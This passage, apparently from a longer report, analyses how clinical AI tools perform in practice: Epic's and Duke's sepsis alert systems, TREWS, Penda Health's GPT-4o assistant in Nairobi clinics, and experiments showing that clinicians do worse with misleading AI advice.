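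Epic was right that the threshold should depend on who gets the alerts. But raising it can only reduce the number of sepsis cases the model catches, and the model was already missing two-thirds of all cases. Identifying the 183 patients is a real benefit, provided that staff are still reading the alerts when those patients trigger them.

Later work at Michigan supported the suspicion that the model relied on signs of what doctors were already doing. When researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment, the model's accuracy was no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

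### Epic's second version

Epic released a new sepsis prediction model in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain it on data from their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

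Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases. Between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients then had sepsis, so staff would check four to eight patients to find one case. The AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The model's correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site.

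A hospital cannot simply copy another's alert threshold, though. The threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, the researchers excluded the 30 per cent of sepsis cases that fell into this gap, so catching 60 per cent of the rest means catching 42 per cent of all cases. As with the rejected photographs in Thailand, the accuracy figure covers only the patients for whom the system produced a usable result.

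The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody treated did not count as cases. An evaluation that uses this definition cannot show whether the model finds patients whose sepsis clinicians missed.

Dutta and colleagues ran the new model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, without showing the scores to staff. Of these patients, 5,832 had sepsis by the definition researchers use most, but only 2,366 did by the one used for American hospital quality reports. At a threshold that caught 82 per cent of cases under the first definition, staff would have had to check 8.7 patients per case. The AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the team used only predictions from before the first lactate order, but it did not fall when they used only those from before cultures or antibiotics. The new model's predictions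 may still depend partly on doctors already suspecting sepsis, but much less than the old model's did.

A model can also look better or worse depending on whether an evaluation counts patients or predictions. Most studies take each patient's highest score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did this for 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, and found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they checked every hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly results are closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift. Tufts used the model without local retraining, which probably explains part of the drop, because Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84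 for the same eight-hour window with a retrained model.

Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one to reduce the alert burden. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and in their simulation an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same thing, the AUC fell to 0.53. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert soon after arrival, and the mute then hides the true alert that follows. Hospitals that mute alerts should therefore check which true alerts they lose.

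### Sepsis Watch at Duke

An earlier warning system for deteriorating patients at Duke had caused alert fatigue among staff without improving outcomes, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020). In 2016 the hospital began again with a team of statisticians, data scientists, nurses, information technology managers, and doctors from the emergency department, wards and intensive care. The team designed the working routine and the model at the same time, and put much effort into finding out what each group needed before anyone wrote code.

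The most important decision was who should get the alerts. The team thought that the emergency department's staff were too tired of alerts, so it chose the rapid response nurses, who work throughout the hospital and are used to critically ill patients. On each 12-hour shift, one of these nurses carried a tablet along with her other duties. She reviewed the patients on the screen and telephoned an emergency physician about everyone who met the criteria for sepsis or had a high risk score. A patient moved to the treatment list only if the physician agreed. The list then tracked each step due within three and six hours, because the team had found that patients often got the first treatments but not the follow-up, a problem that better predictions would not have solved.

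The team also set the threshold to suit the nurse's workload, with no more than four high-risk alerts an hour. In practice, about 14 patients a day met the sepsis criteria and another seven were at high risk, about 21 in all. Epic's first model would have flagged about 22 patients a day at Michigan, counting only first alerts, though Michigan's figure covers a whole hospital and Duke's covers one emergency department. Still, a number of alerts that seems unmanageable when spread among hundreds of busy people can be manageable for one trained nurse who expects them. Epic said the low threshold was appropriate for this kind of user.

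Duke's model was a recurrent neural network, a type of deep learning suited to measurements that arrive over time. The developers built it with data from 42,000 hospital stays, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. Its inputs included antibiotics and lactate tests, because these improved its performance. Its warnings may therefore have reflected doctors' existing suspicions, as those of Epic's first model did. The routine made this less wasteful, because a call about a patient the doctor already suspected of having sepsis could still prompt the next step of treatment.

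Before launch, the model ran silently on live data for three months, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases. An early version of the app let nurses "snooze" a patient for 12 hours. The designers met the nurses repeatedly and replaced this version with one that kept every patient visible. This avoids the problem that Tuttle and colleagues later found with muting.

All this took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees. That is more than four years of full-time work for one person, and the system started in a single emergency department.

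### The nurses' unplanned work

The rapid response nurses had previously had little contact with emergency physicians. Now they had to call them about patients the physicians were already treating. The project team foresaw some of the difficulty and spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the two groups in the month before the launch. It called Sepsis Watch a "tool" and avoided the term "artificial intelligence" altogether.

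Much of the work still fell to the nurses once the system was running. Elish and Watkins (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, call it repair work. They argue that a new system breaks existing working relationships, which someone must mend before the technology can work. At Duke, the nurses had to work out how to present a risk score to doctors who ranked above them, and to manage the doctors' reactions. They also used what they knew about the team's schedules, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*. Nobody had listed these tasks in the design, and Elish and Watkins found that such work is often unseen and undervalued.

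Some doctors were indifferent or suspicious, and asked why the system had picked out a particular patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," says Dina Sarro, one of the nurses who phoned them, in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. She had no explanation to give because clinical leaders had accepted a model that was hard to interpret in return for better performance. They reasoned that the treatment for sepsis is much the same whatever its cause, which was sensible as far as treatment went but did not help nurses answer doctors' questions.

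Other repairs led to changes in the system. The nurses at first called a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on, but they soon began calling the patient's bedside nurse directly. They also made a standard paper form to use alongside the tablet. The developers then added some of the missing functions to the app, including longer comments and a mark for treatments that a doctor had ordered but nobody had yet given. Despite two years of consultation, these needs became clear only when nurses used the system on real shifts.

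Sendak and colleagues reported that nurses used Sepsis Watch continuously throughout the pilot, and Duke extended it to two community hospitals in June 2019. But they gave no patient results from after the launch. Before it, 51 per cent of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours, and 9 per cent died in hospital. The team planned to compare these figures with those from after the launch, but any difference could also reflect the extra training and anything else that changed at the hospital in the meantime. Sarro and Elish both co-wrote the paper, so the accounts of how the system came into use are not fully independent of one another.

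### TREWS and its mortality figures

The developers of TREWS built it from five years of records from three hospitals. The model recognises several patterns of sepsis and accounts for conditions that can look like it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* explains that, after clinicians' feedback, the developers made the system wait for a sign that an organ was failing before alerting. Waiting should reduce false alarms, but it also shortens the warning the system is meant to give.

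Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS generated 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters. Staff entered an evaluation for 89 per cent of the alerts, and for 73 per cent within three hours. The system caught 82 per cent of sepsis cases. Of the alerts that staff evaluated, 38 per cent were for patients who turned out to have sepsis.

| Model and place | Share of sepsis cases caught | Patients or alerts checked per case |
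|---|---|---|
| Epic, first version, Michigan | 33% | 8.3 |
| Epic, second version, four health systems | 60% (set by the researchers) | 4 to 8 |
| Epic, second version, Mass General Brigham | 82% | 8.7 |
| Epic, second version, Tufts | 62% | 7 |
| TREWS, five hospitals | 82% | 2.6 |

TREWS looks by far the best, but the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. Its 38 per cent excludes alerts that nobody evaluated, and the studies did not all use the same definition of sepsis.

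In the main study of TREWS, published in 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues examined whether answering alerts saves lives. The system monitored 590,736 patients, and the researchers analysed 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reported that in-hospital mortality was 18.7 per cent lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. This is a relative reduction, not 18.7 fewer deaths per hundred patients. The researchers adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, and described the result as an association.

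They had good reason for this caution. Suppose 2,000 patients have sepsis and answering an alert makes no difference to any of them. Half come in on quiet shifts, when staff answer 80 per cent of alerts promptly and 10 per cent of patients die. The rest come in on busy shifts, when staff answer 30 per cent promptly and 15 per cent of patients die because all their care is slower. Of the 1,100 patients whose alerts are answered promptly, 125 die, or 11.4 per cent. Of the other 900, 125 also die, or 13.9 per cent. Mortality is 18 per cent lower in the first group only because more of those patients came in on quiet shifts.

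The example does not show that this happened with TREWS. Bias could also make the benefit look smaller than it was, because staff may respond fastest to the patients who look worst. Adjustment can correct only for what is in the records, which contain little about how overstretched a team was on a particular evening. A randomised trial uses chance to select which patients have an alert that staff can see, so busy shifts and very sick patients tend to be spread evenly between the groups.

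TREWS monitored all the patients in the analysis. Even if prompt responses to its warnings save lives, comparing these patients with one another cannot show how many would have received prompt treatment in a hospital without the system.

### Evidence from a randomised trial

A smaller study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, did randomise patients. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues tested a sepsis flag in the emergency department's records together with an automatic message to a pharmacist. Of 598 patients with sepsis, 285 had the flag and message and 313 had standard care. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review. Patients in the warning group also spent a median of 24.1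 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for those in standard care. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reported that the difference in hospital mortality was not statistically significant, but a trial this small could easily miss a modest effect on deaths.

The flag probably came from Epic's first model, which MetroHealth used for its alerts until it switched to the second in 2023. If so, a model with poor discrimination still helped patients get antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner when the hospital also messaged a pharmacist, who could prepare the drug. The trial tested the flag and the message together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

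### What user involvement can explain

Clinicians' involvement in design may explain only part of the advantage that Sepsis Watch and TREWS have over Epic's vendor-supplied system. Epic's second version roughly halved the number of patients staff must check per case through a better model and local retraining. The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues changed nothing else about how their alerts worked, and nurses and doctors had no new role. Wong and colleagues also note that published AUCs for Sepsis Watch and TREWS are generally higher than those for Epic's second version, so the models in those two systems may account for some of the advantage.

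User involvement more plausibly explains why people answered the alerts. One warning system at Duke exhausted the staff, while the next, which nurses and doctors helped design, stayed in use. Clinicians answered nearly nine in ten TREWS alerts after its developers changed the timing to suit them. But Duke also assigned the alerts to nurses with critical care experience, trained them, and had the support of senior managers. A hospital could do all of that with a system bought from a vendor. Nobody has yet compared hospitals that use the same model and the same number of nurses but differ in whether staff helped design the routine, so the separate effect of involving them is unknown.

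## A language-model assistant in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, has built two versions of an assistant called AI Consult. Both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model that reads and writes ordinary text, so it can comment on almost any illness. The versions differed mainly in how the advice reached the clinician. Partway through a study, Penda also began coaching its staff to act on the advice, so its clinics give some idea of what presentation and staff support add to a model.

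Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship but is not a doctor. According to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, more than 100 of these officers handle over 1,000 visits a day, seeing patients of all ages with all kinds of complaints.

### The version that clinicians had to open

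In the first version, launched in February 2024, an officer clicked a button in the patient's electronic record, chose a type of feedback and read the model's reply. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4 to 47 per cent of visits over eight months. Some officers opened the assistant only when a case seemed complex or unclear. Opening it selectively saves time, but an officer who is confident and wrong never sees the advice. Network failures and suggestions of drugs not available in Kenya also put people off.

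Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and judged that the model had made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 of them, or 7.8 per cent. At that rate the audit should have found about eight such cases, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

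The officers fully or partly adopted 58 per cent of the harmful recommendations, but only 22 per cent of the beneficial ones. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the 37 most serious cases, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer can "follow" advice like that by doing nothing, whereas helpful advice usually requires a change of plan. This explains part of the gap without assuming that officers preferred bad advice. These cases are still a safety problem, because the patient gets no protection when the assistant endorses the officer's mistake.

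### When the assistant runs and what the colours mean

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs without being asked. The officer fills in fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time she finishes typing in one of them and moves on, the record system sends the model everything she has written so far. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider:

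- *Green* means no concerns. A tick appears and the officer need not do anything.
- *Yellow* means a moderate concern. A ringing bell appears, and she can choose whether to open the message.
- *Red* means a safety-critical problem. A pop-up appears, and she must view and acknowledge it before she can continue.

After acknowledging a red warning, the officer may change her plan or keep it. The assistant only makes recommendations, and she makes the final decision at every level.

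The colours limit how often the assistant interrupts. During the first study it returned 155,450 responses in 20,589 visits, or between seven and eight per visit. Showing each one as a pop-up would almost certainly have caused alert fatigue. At the start of the study, about 45 per cent of visits still had a red warning the first time the model checked one of the fields.

Penda set the threshold for each colour by rewriting the model's instructions and the examples in them. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, triggered a red warning because officers need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. In early testing, gaps in the patient's history also triggered many red warnings. The missing details were reasonable to ask for, but recording them all would have changed the officers' workflow too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. After officers complained, it also stopped the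 assistant from asking for tests the clinics could not do.

Penda had to adjust the timing of the model's checks as much as the thresholds. It had first intended to run the model when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Testing also revealed a loop in which acknowledging one red warning made the model check a half-written note, which could trigger another warning. The green tick was added later because, without it, officers waited to see whether a warning was coming.

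### The first study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 57 officers who had it with 49 who did not. They report 39,849 visits in total, but the two groups in their tables add up to 39,579.

To measure errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which officers had the assistant. They scored the history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. When two physicians scored the same visit, they agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. This disagreement makes individual ratings unreliable, but it should affect the officers with and without the assistant about equally.

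The assistant also ran for the officers in the comparison group, with its responses hidden. Penda could therefore see which warnings they would have received and whether they corrected the problem unprompted.

### Coaching and unresolved warnings

Penda's main measure of use was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response in at least one category was red. In the first weeks the rate was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups, so officers who could see the warnings left nearly as many problems unresolved as officers who could not.

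Penda staff then watched officers at work in every clinic and found practical causes. Many simultaneous requests had slowed the system down, so warnings arrived too late. Penda rewrote the code, which brought the average response time below three seconds. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

In March Penda began a more active campaign. Experienced officers at each clinic acted as peer champions and showed colleagues how they used the assistant. Managers offered individual coaching, and training sessions covered real cases in which a red warning had improved care. Each officer also received her own left-in-red rate and a ranking against her peers, which surprised many officers.

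The rate fell to 20 per cent among officers with the assistant and stayed at about 40 per cent among those without it. The share of visits with a red response at the first check also fell, from 45 to 35 per cent, which suggests that officers had learned to avoid some problems before any warning appeared. Despite the campaign, the rate rose towards the end among the officers who left the most warnings unresolved.

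### Results for rated errors

The main analysis covers the period from 1 March, when the campaign began. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error. If the assistant reduces errors by a share *r* and prevents one error in every *n* visits, the error rate without it is 1/(*nr*). For treatment errors, that is 1/(13.9 × 0.127), or 57 per cent.

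| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March | Error rate from March, without the assistant | Error rate from March, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 57% | 49% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors could have been due to chance. From March, all four reductions were statistically significant. Korom and colleagues take the larger reductions as evidence that active deployment helped, and the fall in unresolved warnings supports this view. But the uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap, and by March the officers also had more experience and a faster system. To isolate the effect of coaching, Penda would have had to coach only some of the officers who had the assistant.

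The physicians could judge only what the officers had written. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters in the group with the assistant and 490 in the group without it. An officer can sometimes clear a red warning by recording a question she had already asked, which improves the record without changing the care. This probably explains part of the large improvement in history-taking, but it is less likely to explain the drop in wrong prescriptions.

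The physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits even when officers had the assistant. The rate was 68 per cent where the assistant's last response on treatment was red and 34 per cent where it was green. A green response therefore indicates a lower risk of error but does not rule one out, and an officer who treats it as clearance is open to automation bias.

The extra checking made visits longer. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the assistant and 13.0 without it, a considerable difference in a busy clinic.

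### Patients' health in the first study

When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8 per cent of those whose officer had the assistant said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39 per cent of patients answered. How patients felt was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients who had received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate medicine, perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

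Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients in the assistant group. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the assistant's advice had caused harm. One patient in each group died. The patient in the comparison group was a young adult with chest pain, for whom the assistant had generated hidden red warnings with a recommendation for closer examination. The patient in the assistant group was an infant with a low oxygen level, for whom it had generated red warnings with a recommendation to give oxygen. It is unclear whether the officer saw those warnings, because the pop-ups did not appear reliably early in the rollout.

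The reviewers thought both deaths might have been preventable if officers had seen the warnings and acted on them. The advice was specific enough to make this plausible. A red warning alone would be weak evidence of this, since more than a third of all visits ended with one at that stage.

The assistant also seems to have helped in some cases. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an officer named Njeri who heard a suspicious sound in an infant's heart. She credited the assistant with helping her find it and said she would have missed it on any other day. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

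### The randomised trial

A larger test of the assistant's effect on health began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended, and its results appeared in June 2026. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the assistant and analysed data from 9,347 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

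Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) with the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the assistant, but the plausible range was from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The difference probably reversed after adjustment because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the assistant group and 401 in the other.

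The trial therefore did not show that the assistant improved patients' health. It was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 per cent, but too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers estimated that the effect lay between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

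Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits gave higher ratings to the written diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of officers who had the assistant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* put this finding in its headline. But the trial found no significant difference in the use of antibiotics for fever, the prescribing of malaria drugs without a positive test, or the diagnosis of high blood pressure. Although some of these comparisons involved few patients, they reflect what officers did more directly than a general rating of their notes does.

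The two studies together suggest why reducing rated errors may not make patients noticeably healthier. Physicians in the first study found treatment errors in about half of visits, while treatment failed for only about 2 per cent of patients in the trial. Most people with a cold recover whether or not they receive an unnecessary antibiotic. Preventing that prescription still saves money and slows the spread of resistant bacteria, but a telephone call to the patient two weeks later will not detect those benefits.

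The trial also added no incentives for officers to use the assistant. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 20 per cent of the warnings fully, 57 per cent partly and 23 per cent not at all. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Officers ignored only 232 warnings completely, so in at least 484 of the unjustified cases they had followed the advice at least in part. Requiring officers to acknowledge a pop-up evidently did not ensure that they responded properly.

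Some officers in the comparison group had probably used the assistant in the first study and kept the habits they learned from it, which would make the groups more alike. The trial cannot show whether a stronger campaign would have improved patients' health, because no group received one.

### OpenAI's part and the limits of one network

OpenAI credits Penda with building the assistant. OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the first study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked at OpenAI. Blinding the physicians reduced the risk of bias in the ratings, and the researchers published their analysis code, but the raw data are not public.

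The trial was more independent than the first study. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no role in its design, analysis or publication, although it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. But two of the trial's authors, Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, also led the first study and hold stock options in Penda.

All these results come from one private, urban network with electronic records, its own laboratories and pharmacies, and years of experience with quality audits. A rural public clinic might benefit more, because its patients may receive worse care, or it might benefit less, because its staff may lack a reliable connection or the drugs the assistant recommends. Penda's results cannot show which effect would be larger. The assistant also used GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. A better model should miss fewer errors, but it would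 not by itself get officers to follow its warnings. They fully followed only a fifth of the red warnings, although nine in ten were sound.

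## Testing nurses and doctors with AI that is sometimes wrong

Researchers usually study how people respond to wrong AI advice outside the clinic, because it would be unethical to deliberately give bad advice about real patients' care. Two experiments in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* used old patient records and recorded heart sounds. In both, people did worse with wrong advice than with no AI.

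### Nurses and intensive-care records

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, who study human-machine systems at Ohio State University, published the first of these experiments in June 2025 and describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases, as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient on a scale that went up to 10.

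Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) adds that most of the students were undergraduates and that every case came with a display of the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied what the AI added to that display:

- nothing
- a prediction, shown as the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention
- annotations that highlighted the data relevant to the patient's condition
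- the prediction and the annotations together

Neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better on every case. The algorithm performed poorly on some patients whom unaided nurses assessed easily. When the display showed a misleading prediction for one of these patients, participants didn't catch the error, and consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, or the reverse.

Adding the annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even though they pointed to data that could contradict it. Shown alone, the annotations influenced the ratings in the same way as the prediction, but less strongly. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away."

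The researchers' further analysis suggests that participants could not reliably tell when the AI was right, rather than that they deliberately left the decision to it. If so, reminding them to stay alert would do little good.

### What "120 per cent worse" means

A participant did well if she was very concerned about the emergency patients and not very concerned about the others. The gap between the two kinds of rating therefore shows how well she told the patients apart. The researchers used the gap without AI as their unit and expressed the AI's effect as a share of it:

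effect = 100 × (change in concern, in the right direction) / (concern for emergencies − concern for non-emergencies, both without AI)

Suppose that unaided nurses rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for patients in no danger, a gap of 3 points. If a correct prediction raises the rating of an emergency from 7 to 8.8, the increase is 60 per cent of that gap, so performance is 60 per cent better. If a misleading prediction lowers the rating to 4, performance is 100 per cent worse, and the nurse is no more worried about the emergency than about a typical patient in no danger. At 120 per cent worse, the rating falls to 3.4, and she is less worried about the emergency than about that typical patient.

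In the experiment, performance was 53 to 67 per cent better when the predictions were most correct and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. These figures measure a shift in participants' concern, not the decisions they would then make, so they do not mean that participants made twice as many mistakes or that twice as many patients would have died.

The AI can still help on average, even though the loss from a misleading prediction is larger than the gain from a correct one. At the middle of each range, a correct prediction adds 60 per cent and a misleading one takes away 108 per cent. If every prediction were one or the other, the average effect would be positive as long as fewer than 36 per cent were misleading. Fairly ordinary software could probably meet that standard, and a hospital that looked only at the average would then approve it.

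### Joint activity testing

Morey, Rayo and Woods want hospitals to look at more than the average. Their method, joint activity testing, means testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, with each reported separately. They began developing it in 2020 and have used it mainly in healthcare and intelligence analysis. A test proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The testers collect realistic cases and rank them by how much challenge they pose, including how wrong the AI is.
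2. They choose a measure of performance, such as the concern rating.
3. People like the intended users work through the cases with and without the AI, and with each version of the display.
4. The testers plot performance against challenge for each version.
5. They look for the point where performance collapses and decide whether to accept the system, reject it or develop it further.

Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls the plot a "joint performance graph" and the tendency to collapse "brittleness". In a short note with the same title, Morey and Rayo add that they designed the method to help predict how people and machines will respond to untested situations. This is its most ambitious and least secure use, because one can infer little about a new kind of failure from a graph that declines gently as cases get harder.

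The researchers warn that no test before deployment can cover everything. They distrust patching, in which developers fix each fault a test finds, because faults the test missed will remain and the patch may add new ones. They prefer to use the results to help staff recognise and recover from failures that nobody foresaw. The method is slow and expensive and relies on experts, and the team is writing software and a guide to make it easier.

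Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) lists two minimum requirements that the researchers propose for any AI in safety-critical work. Tests must evaluate people and AI together, and they must include cases where the AI is weak. To see why the second requirement matters, suppose a hospital tests a warning tool by having nurses decide which of 1,000 patients need urgent care. In 20 cases, the patient is bleeding internally but the AI gives an all-clear.

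| Cases | Number | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does well | 800 | 640 (80%) | 736 (92%) |
| AI does moderately | 180 | 135 (75%) | 144 (80%) |
| AI does badly: internal bleeding | 20 | 18 (90%) | 6 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 793 (79%) | 886 (89%) |

Average accuracy rises by nine percentage points, but the nurses miss 14 bleeding patients instead of 2. They make 105 fewer errors in the other two groups, so the tool does more harm than good if missing a bleeding patient is more than about nine times as bad as one of those errors (105/12 = 8.75). Missing a bleeding patient is clearly that much worse if most of those errors are unnecessary checks on healthy patients. A test with 100 patients would include only about two bleeding cases, so testers have to seek them out.

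### Heart sounds and an AI that gets worse

The second experiment tested whether doctors notice when a reliable AI begins to fail. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced physicians) to listen to 40 recorded heart sounds and classify each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants beforehand that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation.

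The recordings came in four blocks of ten, each half normal and half abnormal. The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves, so that it was right nine times in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and never in the fourth. In the fourth block they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as a further clue that the system was malfunctioning.

With the AI's help, physicians classified 81 per cent of the sounds correctly in the first block and 58 per cent in the last. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong in the last block, physicians accepted its wrong answer 42 per cent of the time there. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned a decline in the AI's reliability unprompted. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 reported it.

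Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, the physicians scored about nine points below the AI, so they failed the first standard. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than unaided physicians, so they failed the second. If a hospital adopts the first standard, oversight of a very accurate system is hard to justify. Under the second standard, oversight can succeed even if the person never improves on the AI.

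### Why judging first did not help

A common proposal for keeping people alert is cognitive forcing, in which they have to make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. In theory, people who see the answer first anchor on it and look for evidence to support it. If they have already reached their own conclusion, they can compare it with the AI's.

Half of the physicians classified each sound and stated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The other half saw the AI's answer first. In the last block, the first group scored 52 per cent and the second 65 per cent, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected the first group to catch more errors. Each block had ten sounds, so the difference was little more than one sound per physician. This is weak evidence that this kind of cognitive forcing does harm, but there was no sign that it helps.

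Among physicians who judged before seeing the AI's answer, initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first. Their final accuracy fell because they abandoned some of their correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their initial answers also fell, sooner than their trust in the AI did.

A calculation suggests why. Suppose a physician is right about 80 per cent of the sounds on her own, and her errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the two disagree in a share

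0.8(1 − *a*) + 0.2*a* = 0.8 − 0.6*a*.

She and the AI disagree on about three sounds in the first block and on eight in the last. She can infer from this that one of them is doing badly, but not which. The researchers have told her that the AI is 96 per cent accurate. She has no such figure for herself, and the procedure does not reveal the correct answers, so it is reasonable for her to doubt herself. Cognitive forcing gives her an independent opinion but no evidence that it is better than the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively offer a similar explanation.

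If that is right, better information about the AI's reliability should help more than changing the order of steps. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, describes an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of presenting an AI's performance. Participants made better decisions when they saw how the AI had done on similar earlier cases, especially when it was confident and wrong. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve decisions.

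Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer can work well when the AI is good. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists made a diagnosis and then reviewed an AI's suggestions. They corrected between 35 and 47 per cent of their initial mistakes. They also dropped some correct diagnoses, but every one of them improved overall. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested both orders in a randomised trial. Clinicians improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, according to a summary in *AI Consilium* (2026). Reviewing the AI's answer second therefore helps with a good system and hurts with a failing one. Cognitive forcing may still be worthwhile as practice because it could slow deskilling, though it takes more time.

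### When people and AI do better than either alone

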